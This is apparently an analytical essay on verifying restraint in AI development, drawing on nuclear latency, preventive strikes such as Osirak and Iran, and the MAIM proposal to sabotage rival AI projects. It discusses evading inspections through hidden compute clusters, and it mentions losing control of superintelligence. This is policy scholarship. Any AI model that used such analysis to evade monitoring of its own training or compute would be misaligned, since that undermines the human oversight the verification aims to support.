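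Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 Iraq war would have been avoided if inspections had not threatened Saddam's security. Other scholars have objected that inspectors could never prove that Iraq had no hidden programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group later searched the country thoroughly at modest cost, but that search took place under American occupation, so it is a poor guide to what a sovereign government would allow. Inspectors also returned in November 2002 and reported the following March that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and the United States invaded anyway. The case better supports the narrower claim that a state can stop its forbidden work, keep its latency, and have no safe way to prove that it has stopped.

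Other NPT violations also count against the idea that the most latent states are the most likely to cheat. Up to 2011, the IAEA's board found six members in breach of their safeguards obligations: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. None began with anything like the nuclear industry of Japan or West Germany. These states often had to cheat to get close to a bomb at all, while Japan and West Germany could get close legally and also had American protection.

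### Why West Germany let inspectors in

In the late 1960s West Germany had a growing nuclear industry that it did not want to give up, and the Soviet Union was deeply suspicious of it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses American records of West Germany's talks with Washington to explain why the country accepted inspections. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use IAEA inspectors to steal civilian nuclear technology. They raised no wider military concern, since a tour of a nuclear plant reveals little about tanks or air bases. They also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

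West German engineers argued for measuring the flow of nuclear material at a few agreed points in each plant, instead of letting inspectors roam, and the preamble to the NPT endorses that principle. West Germany signed in 1969 and opened an enrichment plant in 1985. It had given up very little capacity, so complying was easy, much as the insurance argument predicts. American troops and nuclear weapons on its soil were probably at least as important, because a country without them would have had far more to lose if the treaty failed. The emphasis on declared material made inspections acceptable to industrial states, but it also left the gap that Iraq used.

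Vaynman and Volpe put the West German case into a more general theory, which sorts technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and inspectors need to see more when it is low. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If a technology is highly integrated, inspectors are more likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses and is mostly separate from other military and economic activity. States therefore needed intrusive inspections and could allow them with less risk of exposing other secrets.

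They assessed 24 weapons technologies and found the worst arms control record where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widespread. They call this the "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since about 1970. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. According to War on the Rocks, talks on adding one failed because of ordinary disputes, such as those over export controls, as well as the technology.

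### Where AI falls on the two scales

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too. An army's model and a bank's model can run on the same chips, and any difference between them may be hidden in software. AI is also spreading through most of the economy and most branches of the armed forces, so a government that let inspectors examine its models might reveal much more than whether it was complying.

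Their forecast is about controlling military uses of AI, whereas a limit on training compute would apply to every large run. Inspectors would need to know only how much computation went into a model, not whether it was meant for a bank or an army. Coe and Vaynman consider a similar idea for the 1930s, a ban on making any motor vehicles, which would have been easier to verify than a limit on armoured forces but would have sacrificed everything that cars and lorries did for the economy. A compute limit would sacrifice less because people could keep using existing models, though they would have to do without better ones. Verification would be easier than under a limit on military uses, but inspectors would still have to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work on the same chips.

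The forecast also goes beyond its evidence. Vaynman and Volpe left out of their dataset technologies that only support other weapons or form part of them, such as microprocessors. They describe AI as an enabling technology for many other capabilities, so their own rules would probably exclude much of it. Five cases from other fields are weak support for calling the challenges of controlling AI insurmountable, though it may well be as hard to control as cyber weapons.

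A technology's military and civilian uses can also become easier to tell apart. Talks in 1964 on freezing the number of missiles failed partly because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open pads. The superpowers then agreed to limit their missiles without on-site inspections. Satellites have become harder to classify, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Serving AI customers could become easier to distinguish from training large models if companies served customers from chips that were unsuitable for large training runs, and trained only at a few separate sites. That would be expensive for companies, which now profit from using the same chips for both, so governments would probably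 have to require it.

AI looks worse on integration. Large training clusters are fairly rare, and in that respect they resemble enrichment plants more than cars. But the same building may hold customers' private data, a company's most valuable methods and work for an intelligence agency. Inspectors who could read the training code would see techniques that their own country's developers would want. If careless inspections leaked those techniques, they would harm the company and could also shorten the response window that inspections are meant to protect. In Gan's simple formula for catch-up time, a leak that made the follower learn from the leader 10 per cent faster would cut a 12-month window by roughly half a month.

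*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence (2023)* discusses the conflict between transparency and security, but notes that states have sometimes limited weapons even in wartime. Baker is also more hopeful, if someone develops the privacy-preserving checks his proposals depend on. Mechanisms built into the chips would work rather like the sensor that would have identified banned missiles, though they would have to withstand a government determined to defeat them. Governments might still dislike having inspectors near sensitive equipment, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They also inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, which supports Baker's case for starting with a limited system.

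These mechanisms would help most at data centres that inspectors already know about. If a government hid a cluster elsewhere, inspectors who checked only declared sites would be in much the same position as those who counted reactor fuel at Tuwaitha. A full register of chips from the factory onwards would narrow that gap, but it would be hard to apply to chips already smuggled or to those a country made for itself.

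Vaynman and Volpe suggest that if capabilities prove too hard to inspect, states could agree to limit their behaviour instead, for example by promising not to use AI to attack each other's power grids. Such an attack would be easier to notice than a training run, so most inspections would be unnecessary. But other states could respond only after the damage was done, which would not reassure a government that feared the first use of a new model would be decisive.

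## How latency changes the incentive to strike preventively

A government that expected the first use of a rival's new model to be decisive might attack the project beforehand. Political scientists call this a preventive strike. It aims to stop a rival from gaining a capability, whereas a pre-emptive strike responds to an attack that seems imminent.

Latency both strengthens and weakens the incentive to strike preventively. If a rival has a short breakout time, there is little chance to act once breakout begins, so a nervous government may want to attack early. But a rival that already has the equipment, people and knowledge can also rebuild quickly, so an attack delays it less.

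### Why a promise may not prevent a war

War is wasteful, so two governments should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War* asks why they sometimes don't. Part of its answer is that governments have private information about their own strength and reasons to bluff about it. The other part is the commitment problem. When one state is gaining power, both it and its rival would prefer a guarantee that it won't exploit the rival later to a war. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

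Suppose two states are arguing over a region worth 1 in each of two periods. If the stronger state fights now, it has a 0.7 chance of winning the region for both periods, and fighting costs it 0.2. War is therefore worth

0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2

If it waits, the most the rising state can offer in the first period is the whole region, worth 1. In the second period, the rising state has to concede only what its rival could get by fighting then. If the rival's chance of winning has become *p*, and war still costs 0.2, that is *p* − 0.2. Waiting is worth at most

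1 + (*p* − 0.2) = 0.8 + *p*

Waiting is worth less to the stronger state than the 1.2 it gets from fighting now if *p*, its later chance of winning, is below 0.4. If it expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.7 to 0.3, waiting is worth only 1.1, so it does better by fighting now.

Both states would do better with a deal than with this war. The rising state has a 0.3 chance of winning, so its expected payoff from fighting is 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4. If it instead gave up the whole region now and 0.3 of it later, it would get 0.7 and its rival would get 1.3. But the rival knows that the rising state could get away with conceding only 0.1 in the second period.

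Powell (2006) found much the same mechanism in preventive wars, in attacks that exploit a first-strike advantage, and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. In each case, the danger comes from a large, fast shift in power. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can keep making new concessions. The losses from fighting matter too. If fighting now meant a loss of 0.5, war would be worth 0.9 to the stronger state. It could get more than that from the first period alone, so it would wait however weak it expected to become.

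A state usually gains only a little power by becoming latent, but a breakout could shift the balance a lot within months. Whether that leads to war depends partly on what the rival can see. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that the large, rapid shifts in power that lead to war mostly come from governments' own decisions to arm. If a rival can see the arming and would attack to stop it, the government has good reason not to start. War becomes more likely when the rival is unsure whether the government is arming.

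Suppose, in the same example, that secret arming would cut the stronger state's later chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.2. Waiting is then worth 1 if the rival arms and 1.5 if it doesn't. If the stronger state could see the rival arming, it would attack. The rival would get 0.4 from that war and 0.5 from staying unarmed, so it would stay unarmed. If arming is invisible, the stronger state gains from attacking whenever it thinks the chance that the rival is arming is above 60 per cent. A rational attack could therefore have a nearly 40 per cent chance of hitting a state that had done nothing. Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where the United States found no active nuclear weapons programme.

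A latent state is particularly likely to face this kind of suspicion. It already has the plants and the skills, so outsiders have to guess only whether its leaders have decided to build a weapon.

### When governments have attacked nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on the nuclear facilities of states without nuclear weapons, not including the recent attacks on Iran. Most came during wars already under way. Allied commandos and bombers attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, for example, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. The political science site Good Authority counted only two peacetime strikes in the same record, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

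Governments have considered preventive attacks on nuclear facilities more often than they have carried them out. Egypt made plans in 1967 to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona. Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and called it off at the last minute. American officials considered bombing North Korea in 1994. The Soviet Union asked Washington to help it attack a South African plant in the 1970s, and got no encouragement.

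In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on nuclear programs, and serious plans for such attacks, between 1941 and 2000. They found that states were more likely to attack another state's program, or consider it, if they had already fought that state, if it was highly authoritarian, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. In 2020, other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for past conflict. This rules out a calculation error but doesn't test the theory on new cases.

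Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred attackers, but the individual cases are less clear. By Fuhrmann's account, the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe, and India worried that other countries would condemn it. The dataset still includes plans dropped for such reasons as attacks that governments considered. Fear of retaliation may therefore stop some governments from launching an attack even if it does little to stop them from planning one.

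In his later work on latent deterrence, Fuhrmann found that the risk of preventive attack was concentrated among states racing for a bomb. This fits the commitment problem, since a restrained state threatens a smaller and slower shift in power. For example, no government is known to have planned an attack on Japan's reprocessing plant. But restraint may not protect a state if a potential attacker doubts it, and in 1981 Israel bombed a French-supplied civilian reactor in Iraq that was under IAEA safeguards.

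Leaders of the same country can also disagree about how dangerous a rival's bomb would be. Rachel Whitlark argues in *All Options on the Table* (2021) that leaders' beliefs about the spread of nuclear weapons, often formed before they take office, help explain who considers force. One of her cases is China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. It deeply worried John F. Kennedy, whose officials discussed options as extreme as using tactical nuclear weapons. Lyndon Johnson was calmer, and in September 1964, a month before China's first test, his administration decided against an unprovoked attack. The comparison is imperfect because a test was much closer by then, and Johnson's advisers still wanted to sound out Moscow about joint action. Still, it suggests that rivals can't judge the risk of attack from capabilities alone.

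### What the Osirak raid did to Iraq's programme

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor shortly before it was due to start operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs. Iraq never replaced the reactor and had no bomb ten years later, so many people long regarded the raid as a model success.

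Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and reached a more mixed verdict. The raid pushed Iraq towards a slower and harder route to a bomb, but it also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarizes her account of the earlier programme, which mostly drifted and had little consistent political support. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. Iraq mainly wanted it to learn skills it could use later if it got a better reactor without safeguards. If inspectors had caught Iraq diverting material, France would probably have stopped supplying fuel.

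The dispute is mostly about what Iraq would have done if Israel had not bombed the reactor. If Saddam would never have organized a serious weapons programme otherwise, the raid created the danger Israel wanted to remove. If he would have started one anyway, perhaps during his war with Iran, the raid deprived the programme of a useful training facility. The new evidence supports the first view for 1981, but nobody can know what he would have wanted by 1985.

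By 1991 Iraq had enriched very little uranium, and its crash programme relied on reactor fuel it already had, though Braut-Hegghammer puts it on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. The raid probably made Iraq more determined, but its new plants had not brought it very close to a bomb.

Braut-Hegghammer suggests in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (International Security) that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the programme is. A state with one reactor and few experts may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, and may not find another supplier. A state that has mastered the fuel cycle can rebuild sooner and has more people with an interest in doing so. A strike could even persuade leaders who were undecided about a bomb that they need one. If so, preventive strikes are less likely to succeed against highly latent states. She presents her argument as a plausible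 hypothesis, and few cases can test it. As she would expect, Syria did not rebuild the reactor it lost in 2007, but the civil war that began there four years later may also explain this.

The political scientist Dan Reiter concluded that preventive attacks on nuclear, chemical and biological programmes "generally fail", according to Duck of Minerva. That seems fair if success means ending a programme for good, but attackers have often accepted a delay instead. The Allied air raid on the Norwegian plant in November 1943 set back production by only a few months, but even that was useful in the middle of a war.

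### The attacks on Iran

In 2011, Braut-Hegghammer warned that attacking Iran, whose nuclear program was already advanced, could speed up its path to a weapon. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June by bombing the enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could otherwise have had a bomb within a year and perhaps within a few months. American intelligence agencies had said that spring that Iran was not building one.

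The decision fits the older pattern well. Iran was authoritarian and openly hostile, and its 60 per cent enriched uranium had cut its estimated breakout time to days. Good Authority had once suggested that two heads of Mossad did not see a nuclear Iran as a threat to Israel's existence because the two countries had never fought a direct war. That changed in 2024, when they exchanged missile and air strikes twice. Israel also badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah and damaged Iranian air defences that year. An attack was therefore less risky than it would have been earlier, and Israel could not be sure the opportunity would last. Fuhrmann had listed Iran's many sites as a reason a strike would be less likely to succeed, but Israel attacked anyway.

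Estimates of the delay varied widely. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months. The director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and the Pentagon settled on one to two years. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi thought Iran could be running some centrifuges again within months. These estimates may conflict less than they seem to, because restarting some centrifuges takes much less time than restoring the whole programme.

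Nearly eighteen months after the first attack, Iran has not resumed enrichment, as far as outsiders can tell. That is longer than the leaked estimate, but it doesn't show how long the damage alone would have prevented enrichment. Iran may have been able to restart sooner and decided not to risk another attack. The United States and Israel also attacked again in February 2026, less than nine months after the first strikes, so nobody can separate the effects of the two campaigns. The second campaign is some evidence that the first had not resolved the problem.

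*Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (2025), an opinion article from the first week of the fighting, cited Iraq's secret programme after Osirak as a warning. There is no public evidence so far that Iran is rushing to build a bomb. But inspectors lost sight of the uranium because of the strikes, so a secret programme would now be harder to find than in 2024. The twelve days of fighting in 2025 also killed far more people than the Osirak strike did, about 1,000 in Iran, by Iranian counts, and about 30 in Israel.

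### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, propose that great powers restrain each other's AI projects by threatening preventive attacks. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it first might dominate everyone else, or lose control of it. Rivals would have reason to prevent either outcome, first with espionage and covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. If every state expects this, none gains by racing for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

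The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work differently. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and if deterrence works, it never has to carry out the threat. Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack first, and it has to decide each time whether a rival's project has gone too far. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined the comparison in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an early commentary for RAND, an American research organization.

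The argument depends on three conditions, any of which could fail. A state must expect a rival's superintelligence to ruin it, it must be willing and able to sabotage the project, and the rival must then give way instead of escalating or hiding the work. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also splits the argument into three claims, the first about what China would expect to happen to it. If each condition had an illustrative 70 per cent chance of holding, all three would hold about a third of the time.

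Many doubts concern whether states can detect a rival's progress. In 1949 American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior officials still did not want to believe it. Modern War Institute argues that there is unlikely to be an equivalent signal for superintelligence, and that people may need time to recognize it even after it exists. Washington was already surprised by how cheaply DeepSeek had trained its models. A state that can't tell how far a rival has progressed might attack too early or too late. Debs and Monteiro worry about this kind of uncertainty.

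*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as an alternative to racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most tasks. It accepts that mutual threats could slow both sides, which would be better than racing, but it considers a permanent halt implausible and warns of military escalation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly judges that mutual sabotage threats are probably safer than an arms race, though states could still build an AI that nobody controls. It notes that states have often sabotaged rivals' military projects, including in Iran and North Korea. Those precedents show that governments are willing to use sabotage, but they are weaker evidence of how well it works. The Stuxnet cyberattack, for example, disabled about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them within months.

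Under a restraint agreement, MAIM might have one advantage over the threat to resume training, because sabotage would punish a cheater without adding another dangerous project. But sabotage would also be an act of force against a nuclear-armed state, so some leaders might find it even harder to order than a return to training.

### How likely an attack is

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two causes of war to the approach of superintelligence and finds a significant risk, mostly from the commitment problem. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, however, Burdette and Demelash (2025) work through three scenarios and judge the probability of war low in absolute terms. They also find that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

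That second finding makes sense in the two-period example, even though the state that is behind seems to have more to fear. A state that already had AGI might have a much better chance of winning now and expect to lose that advantage as soon as others caught up. A state that was behind would have to attack a stronger opponent because of something that hadn't happened yet.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers written for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The contributors disagree about what makes the race dangerous. Sarah Kreps, who had studied attacks on nuclear programmes with Fuhrmann, thinks the riskiest time is a long, uncertain period before AGI, and that faster and more open progress could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because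 it makes companies and countries cut corners. He also warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival could soon neutralize its nuclear weapons.

Fearon's own paper in the collection casts doubt on that last fear. He argues that AGI won't make it possible to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, or to build a reliable defence against one. Planners could never test such an attack realistically, and the defender could respond with decoys, new ways to deliver its weapons and systems cut off from outside networks. If he is right, the United States and China would each remain safe from conquest even if the other got AGI first, and the loss from waiting would be much smaller than MAIM assumes. Several other writers think governments might act on the fear anyway.

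Karl Mueller argues in his paper for Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than how close it really is. He also notes that China might not want to stop American research, because it could let the Americans pay for the breakthroughs, then copy them and try to put them to use faster. In that case, an attack would destroy work that China hoped to steal.

Mueller suggests that states could discourage attacks by protecting their projects, threatening to retaliate, or offering reassurance. But protection is expensive and has to cover many weak points. Retaliation requires knowing who was responsible, which may be hard after covert sabotage. Faults are also common in large training runs, so a developer might miss real sabotage or blame a rival for a broken chip. Reassurance faces the commitment problem again, unless the rising state can give up something that would be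 hard to take back.

Some critics of MAIM have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should prepare to withstand whatever AI a rival develops, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A country confident of surviving a rival's breakout would have much less reason to attack first.

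### How much time a strike on compute would buy

A recent simulation estimates how long destroying AI chips would delay superintelligence in the United States and China. It starts from forecasts of each country's compute, in which China's share of the world total falls from about 14 per cent to 9 per cent by the time of the attack. It combines these with a model of how compute speeds up the discovery of better training methods, taken from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. It then removes some of the compute and measures how much later each country reaches a fixed target.

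Destroying 50 to 90 per cent of a country's compute once made little difference, because new chips soon replaced it. Suppose a country has 1 unit of compute and plans to double its total every six months. An attack destroys 90 per cent, leaving 0.1. If the planned deliveries still arrive, the country has 1.1 units after six months and 3.1 after a year, instead of the planned 4. It is then only about two months behind schedule.

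Attacks that also cut off the supply of new chips caused much longer delays, and continuing to destroy new compute for months or years caused the longest. But no scenario gave a delay of more than three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence. The author's rule of thumb is a delay of one to five years, depending on the attack's timing and scale. Early attacks would work better, but governments would then have the least evidence that an attack was necessary.

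A victim could shorten the delay further by taking over its companies' remaining chips. In the simulation, the government gave nine-tenths of them to the leading developer and stopped using them to serve customers. This nearly cancelled the effect of a fairly large attack. After a smaller one, the leading developer could end up with more compute for research than it would have had in peacetime.

Several assumptions probably make the delays too short. The simulation assumes the victim keeps to its construction plans, but investors and insurers might refuse to back construction after an attack. It also treats better training methods as equally useful at every scale. If Gundlach and his colleagues are right that many of them help mainly in large runs, a country that lost its biggest clusters would also lose some of those benefits. The simulation also leaves out attacks on anything other than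 compute. On the other hand, both the forecast of rapid self-improvement and the target are speculative. The result is best read as a reason to doubt that one round of bombing could stop a determined great power.

### The attacker's calculation

A large data centre is easy to find and takes months or years to build, so in those respects it is a more tempting target than a centrifuge hall under a mountain. But Israel needed to destroy only one reactor in Iraq and one in Syria, while the simulation's author expects a serious attack on American or Chinese compute to involve several dozen sites spread across a huge country. Companies own most of these sites and rent them to customers in many countries, so an attacker would also harm foreign hospitals and banks, and possibly its own firms' suppliers.

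Knowledge is even harder to destroy. After the 2025 strikes, Iran still had its uranium and most of its experts, though Israel had killed several leading nuclear scientists. An AI developer could lose every building and still have copies of its best model, its training methods and nearly all of its staff. If the model the attacker feared already existed, bombing the chips that trained it would be largely pointless, because the owner could run it on far fewer chips.

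The biggest difference is that the most likely targets have nuclear weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran could not threaten to destroy their attackers. No government has made a deliberate peacetime strike on a nuclear-armed state's nuclear programme, although the Soviet Union considered one against China in 1969. In the two-period example, a cost of 0.4 or more makes war a bad choice, and any serious risk of nuclear retaliation would presumably count for more than that. This makes an open attack by the United States or China on the other's home territory very unlikely. Nuclear deterrence offers less protection to compute that American companies operate in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which have no nuclear weapons.

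Cyberattacks change the calculation because they can be cheap and deniable. Mueller points out that lowering the chance of success may not deter an attack that costs almost nothing. An attempt with a 5 per cent chance of causing a delay worth 1 has an expected value of 0.05, so it is still worthwhile at a cost of 0.02. Both sides should probably expect covert sabotage attempts long before either would consider a missile strike. The danger is that the victim might misjudge who was responsible or how far the attacker meant to go.

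A short delay could also matter more in AI than it did in the nuclear case. In Gan's example, slow inspections left a paused leader only two months to respond to a cheating follower. An attack that delayed the follower by six months would give the leader eight months to respond. That would strongly tempt a leader who believed that being overtaken would be fatal.

A nuclear power with little AI of its own, such as Russia, might feel the same temptation toward both leading AI states. It couldn't respond to a breakout by restarting its own frontier training, so it could accept the result, bargain, or threaten to interfere. Its nuclear weapons would make that threat harder to ignore.

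The terms of a restraint agreement could make attacks more or less effective. Bombing is so futile in the simulation because new chips replace the ones destroyed. If the agreement froze each side's stock of chips, a country that lost 90 per cent of them would stay at 10 per cent until it broke the freeze or persuaded the other parties to let it rebuild. Moving the chips to a few registered sites would make inspections easier but would also give each government an accurate list of targets.

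## Whether equal readiness to restart makes restraint stable

Suppose two countries have stopped training more capable models and could restart equally fast. Cheating then seems pointless, because the rival would soon follow. Nuclear strategists have debated the same idea since 1946, for a world where nobody has nuclear weapons but several states could quickly rebuild them.

### Deterrence without weapons

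The idea goes back to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the first serious American plan for controlling nuclear energy. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010) explains that an international authority would have run every dangerous plant. The authority could not stop a government from seizing the plants on its own territory, so the plan was to spread them among the major powers. A government that seized its plants would know that others could seize theirs and build bombs too.

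Jonathan Schell, an American writer and disarmament campaigner, made the fullest case that equal readiness would make restraint stable in *The Abolition* (1984). He argued that people will never forget how to build nuclear weapons, so a state that rebuilt them would soon face rivals doing the same and would end up no better off. States could therefore give up their weapons without a world government to protect them. Schell wrote that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint", because his agreement would let states keep "considerable preparations for the manufacture of nuclear arms" at a defined level of readiness rather than rely on knowledge alone.

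The political scientist Michael Mazarr proposed a much higher level of readiness in *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (1995) and in *Nuclear weapons in a transformed world*, a book he edited two years later. States would partly dismantle their weapons, for example by taking the warheads off the missiles, but would keep the parts and be able to rebuild a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. By Levite and Dalton's test, such a state would be past the threshold, like Pakistan in the early 1990s, while Schell's states would be latent in the ordinary sense.

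Both proposals require less trust between governments than disarmament usually does. Acton (2016) points out in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability* that they rely on the same self-help reasoning that people normally use to dismiss disarmament as unrealistic. But a reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that Schell offered no answer beyond asking the superpowers to agree. Schell accepted in a later essay, *The Power of Abolition*, that if a great power such as Russia broke the agreement, the others could do nothing to stop it except rearm.

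### Schelling's nervous world

The economist Thomas Schelling thought the danger in nuclear disarmament was that countries would rearm. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he compared a disarmed nuclear power to Switzerland, which doesn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. In his view, what matters is how many weapons each government could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs, but he thought India might need only a few weeks or less to rebuild.

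Each government would also have to guess what others had hidden. Schelling notes that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer, and he thinks only a whistle-blower could put the secret at risk. A responsible government would make sure it had some material for a crisis, and would assume that other responsible ones had done the same.

If a major war then seemed likely, everyone would rush to rearm. The first to finish might bomb its enemies' laboratories and plants, or threaten to do so unless they let its inspectors in. It might also attack the enemy's leadership and demand surrender. Schelling concludes that this would be "a nervous world", in which a dozen or so countries would keep rearmament plans on a hair trigger to avoid being second, with practice drills and lists of targets.

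He leaves some room for Schell's mechanism. Governments could make it known that they would promptly match any rearmament, and in a crisis they might even agree to build small arsenals together under the existing inspections. But he gives little reason to expect them to agree in time.

### Whether a few weeks matter

Schell and Schelling agree that the capacity to rebuild nuclear weapons will remain and that a breakout would provoke others to rebuild too. They disagree about whether the response would come soon enough.

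Suppose two states each need *B* weeks to build their first weapons. One starts in secret, and the other finds out after *D* weeks and starts at once. The cheater is then the only armed state for *D* weeks, whatever *B* is. If *B* is 2 and *D* is 3, the cheater has a weapon a week before its rival notices. If *B* is 26, the rival has 23 weeks to try sanctions or a conventional attack before the first bomb exists. Greater readiness on both sides doesn't shorten the cheater's lead, and it leaves less time for any response other than rearming. That counts against Mazarr's proposal to keep weapons only days from completion, unless inspectors can detect reassembly almost immediately.

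In an open crisis, both states start building at the same moment, so the faster one takes the lead. This gives each a reason to practise in peacetime, as Schelling feared.

A lead of a few weeks matters only if a state can do something decisive with it. Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, traces much of Schelling's case to the "seemingly limitless power" he attributes to nuclear weapons. There is some reason to doubt that power, since the United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 yet neither stopped the Soviet bomb programme nor prevented the Berlin blockade of 1948. But it had few bombs for much of that time, and the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe. A state already fighting for its survival might also be more willing to use its first few weapons.

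The nuclear tests of 1998 are mixed evidence. Pakistan tested seventeen days after India, and India did not use its brief lead to attack, as Schell would have expected. But the likelihood of a Pakistani response had not deterred India from testing. Both countries could probably already assemble weapons, so the case is better evidence about Mazarr's virtual arsenals than about states that would have to start by manufacturing the parts.

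The prospect of a matching arsenal may also fail to deter some states from building nuclear weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?* objects that some states seem to want these weapons for reasons other than deterring another state's nuclear weapons. A weak country that fears invasion by a much stronger army might want a bomb even if its enemy would then build one too.

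### Whether the means of rebuilding would survive

A factory can deter another factory only if it survives until its owner needs it. Schelling recalls that the United States took a couple of decades to make its nuclear forces hard to destroy, largely by spreading them out. It placed its Minuteman missiles far enough apart that one enemy weapon could not destroy two.

Disarmament could undo much of this. Storing warheads centrally, away from their missiles, puts them back in one place, and inspections reveal their location to a potential attacker. An enemy could also disable a weapon by destroying the warhead, the missile or the transport between them. Schelling was writing about proposals to separate the parts of existing weapons, but the problem would be at least as serious for a few registered bomb factories.

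Hidden plutonium would partly protect a state against a surprise disarming attack, since an attacker could not destroy a reserve it couldn't find. But the same reserve would violate the agreement and shorten its owner's breakout time. If every state secretly kept a small reserve, all of them might be harder to disarm by surprise, though none could safely admit the reason.

Ford adds that skills would be hard to preserve. Drawing partly on the American weapons laboratories' experience after the Cold War, he warns that a programme that never builds anything could slowly decay. He still thinks the capacity to build weapons can replace some existing ones, which would help states reduce their arsenals even if abolition proved unworkable. That seems the safest use of the idea, because a state with a few surviving weapons would not be helpless while it rebuilt the rest.

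The United States and China would be in a similar position during an AI pause, since both would still have nuclear weapons. A country overtaken in AI could still retaliate against an attack unless its rival's new model could disarm it, which Fearon doubts. Schelling's race to rearm would also be slower in AI, since most crises would end before a large training run did. The more realistic danger is that the first country to restart would use its better model to sabotage the other's idle data centres.

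### Rivals that are nearly equal

We can use Gan's model to estimate roughly how long a near equal would take to catch up. In his main example, the follower is six months behind, and its own research is only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. It needs 12 months to catch up.

A follower that has as much compute as the leader and is also six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Inspectors would have to find a breakout in less than 12 months on average, down from 31. In Gan's example, that much monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. The table shows the results for other rivals. As before, an agreement ends when the response window falls below 6.89 months.

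| Rivals | Window at the start (months) | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Six months apart, main example | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Six months apart, follower has about a fourteenth of the compute | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Six months apart, follower has half the compute | 6.0 | Never |
| Six months apart, equal compute | 4.4 | Never |
| Equal, a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never |
| Equal, a nine-month lead is decisive | 9.0 | 5.7 |
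| Equal, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal, an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

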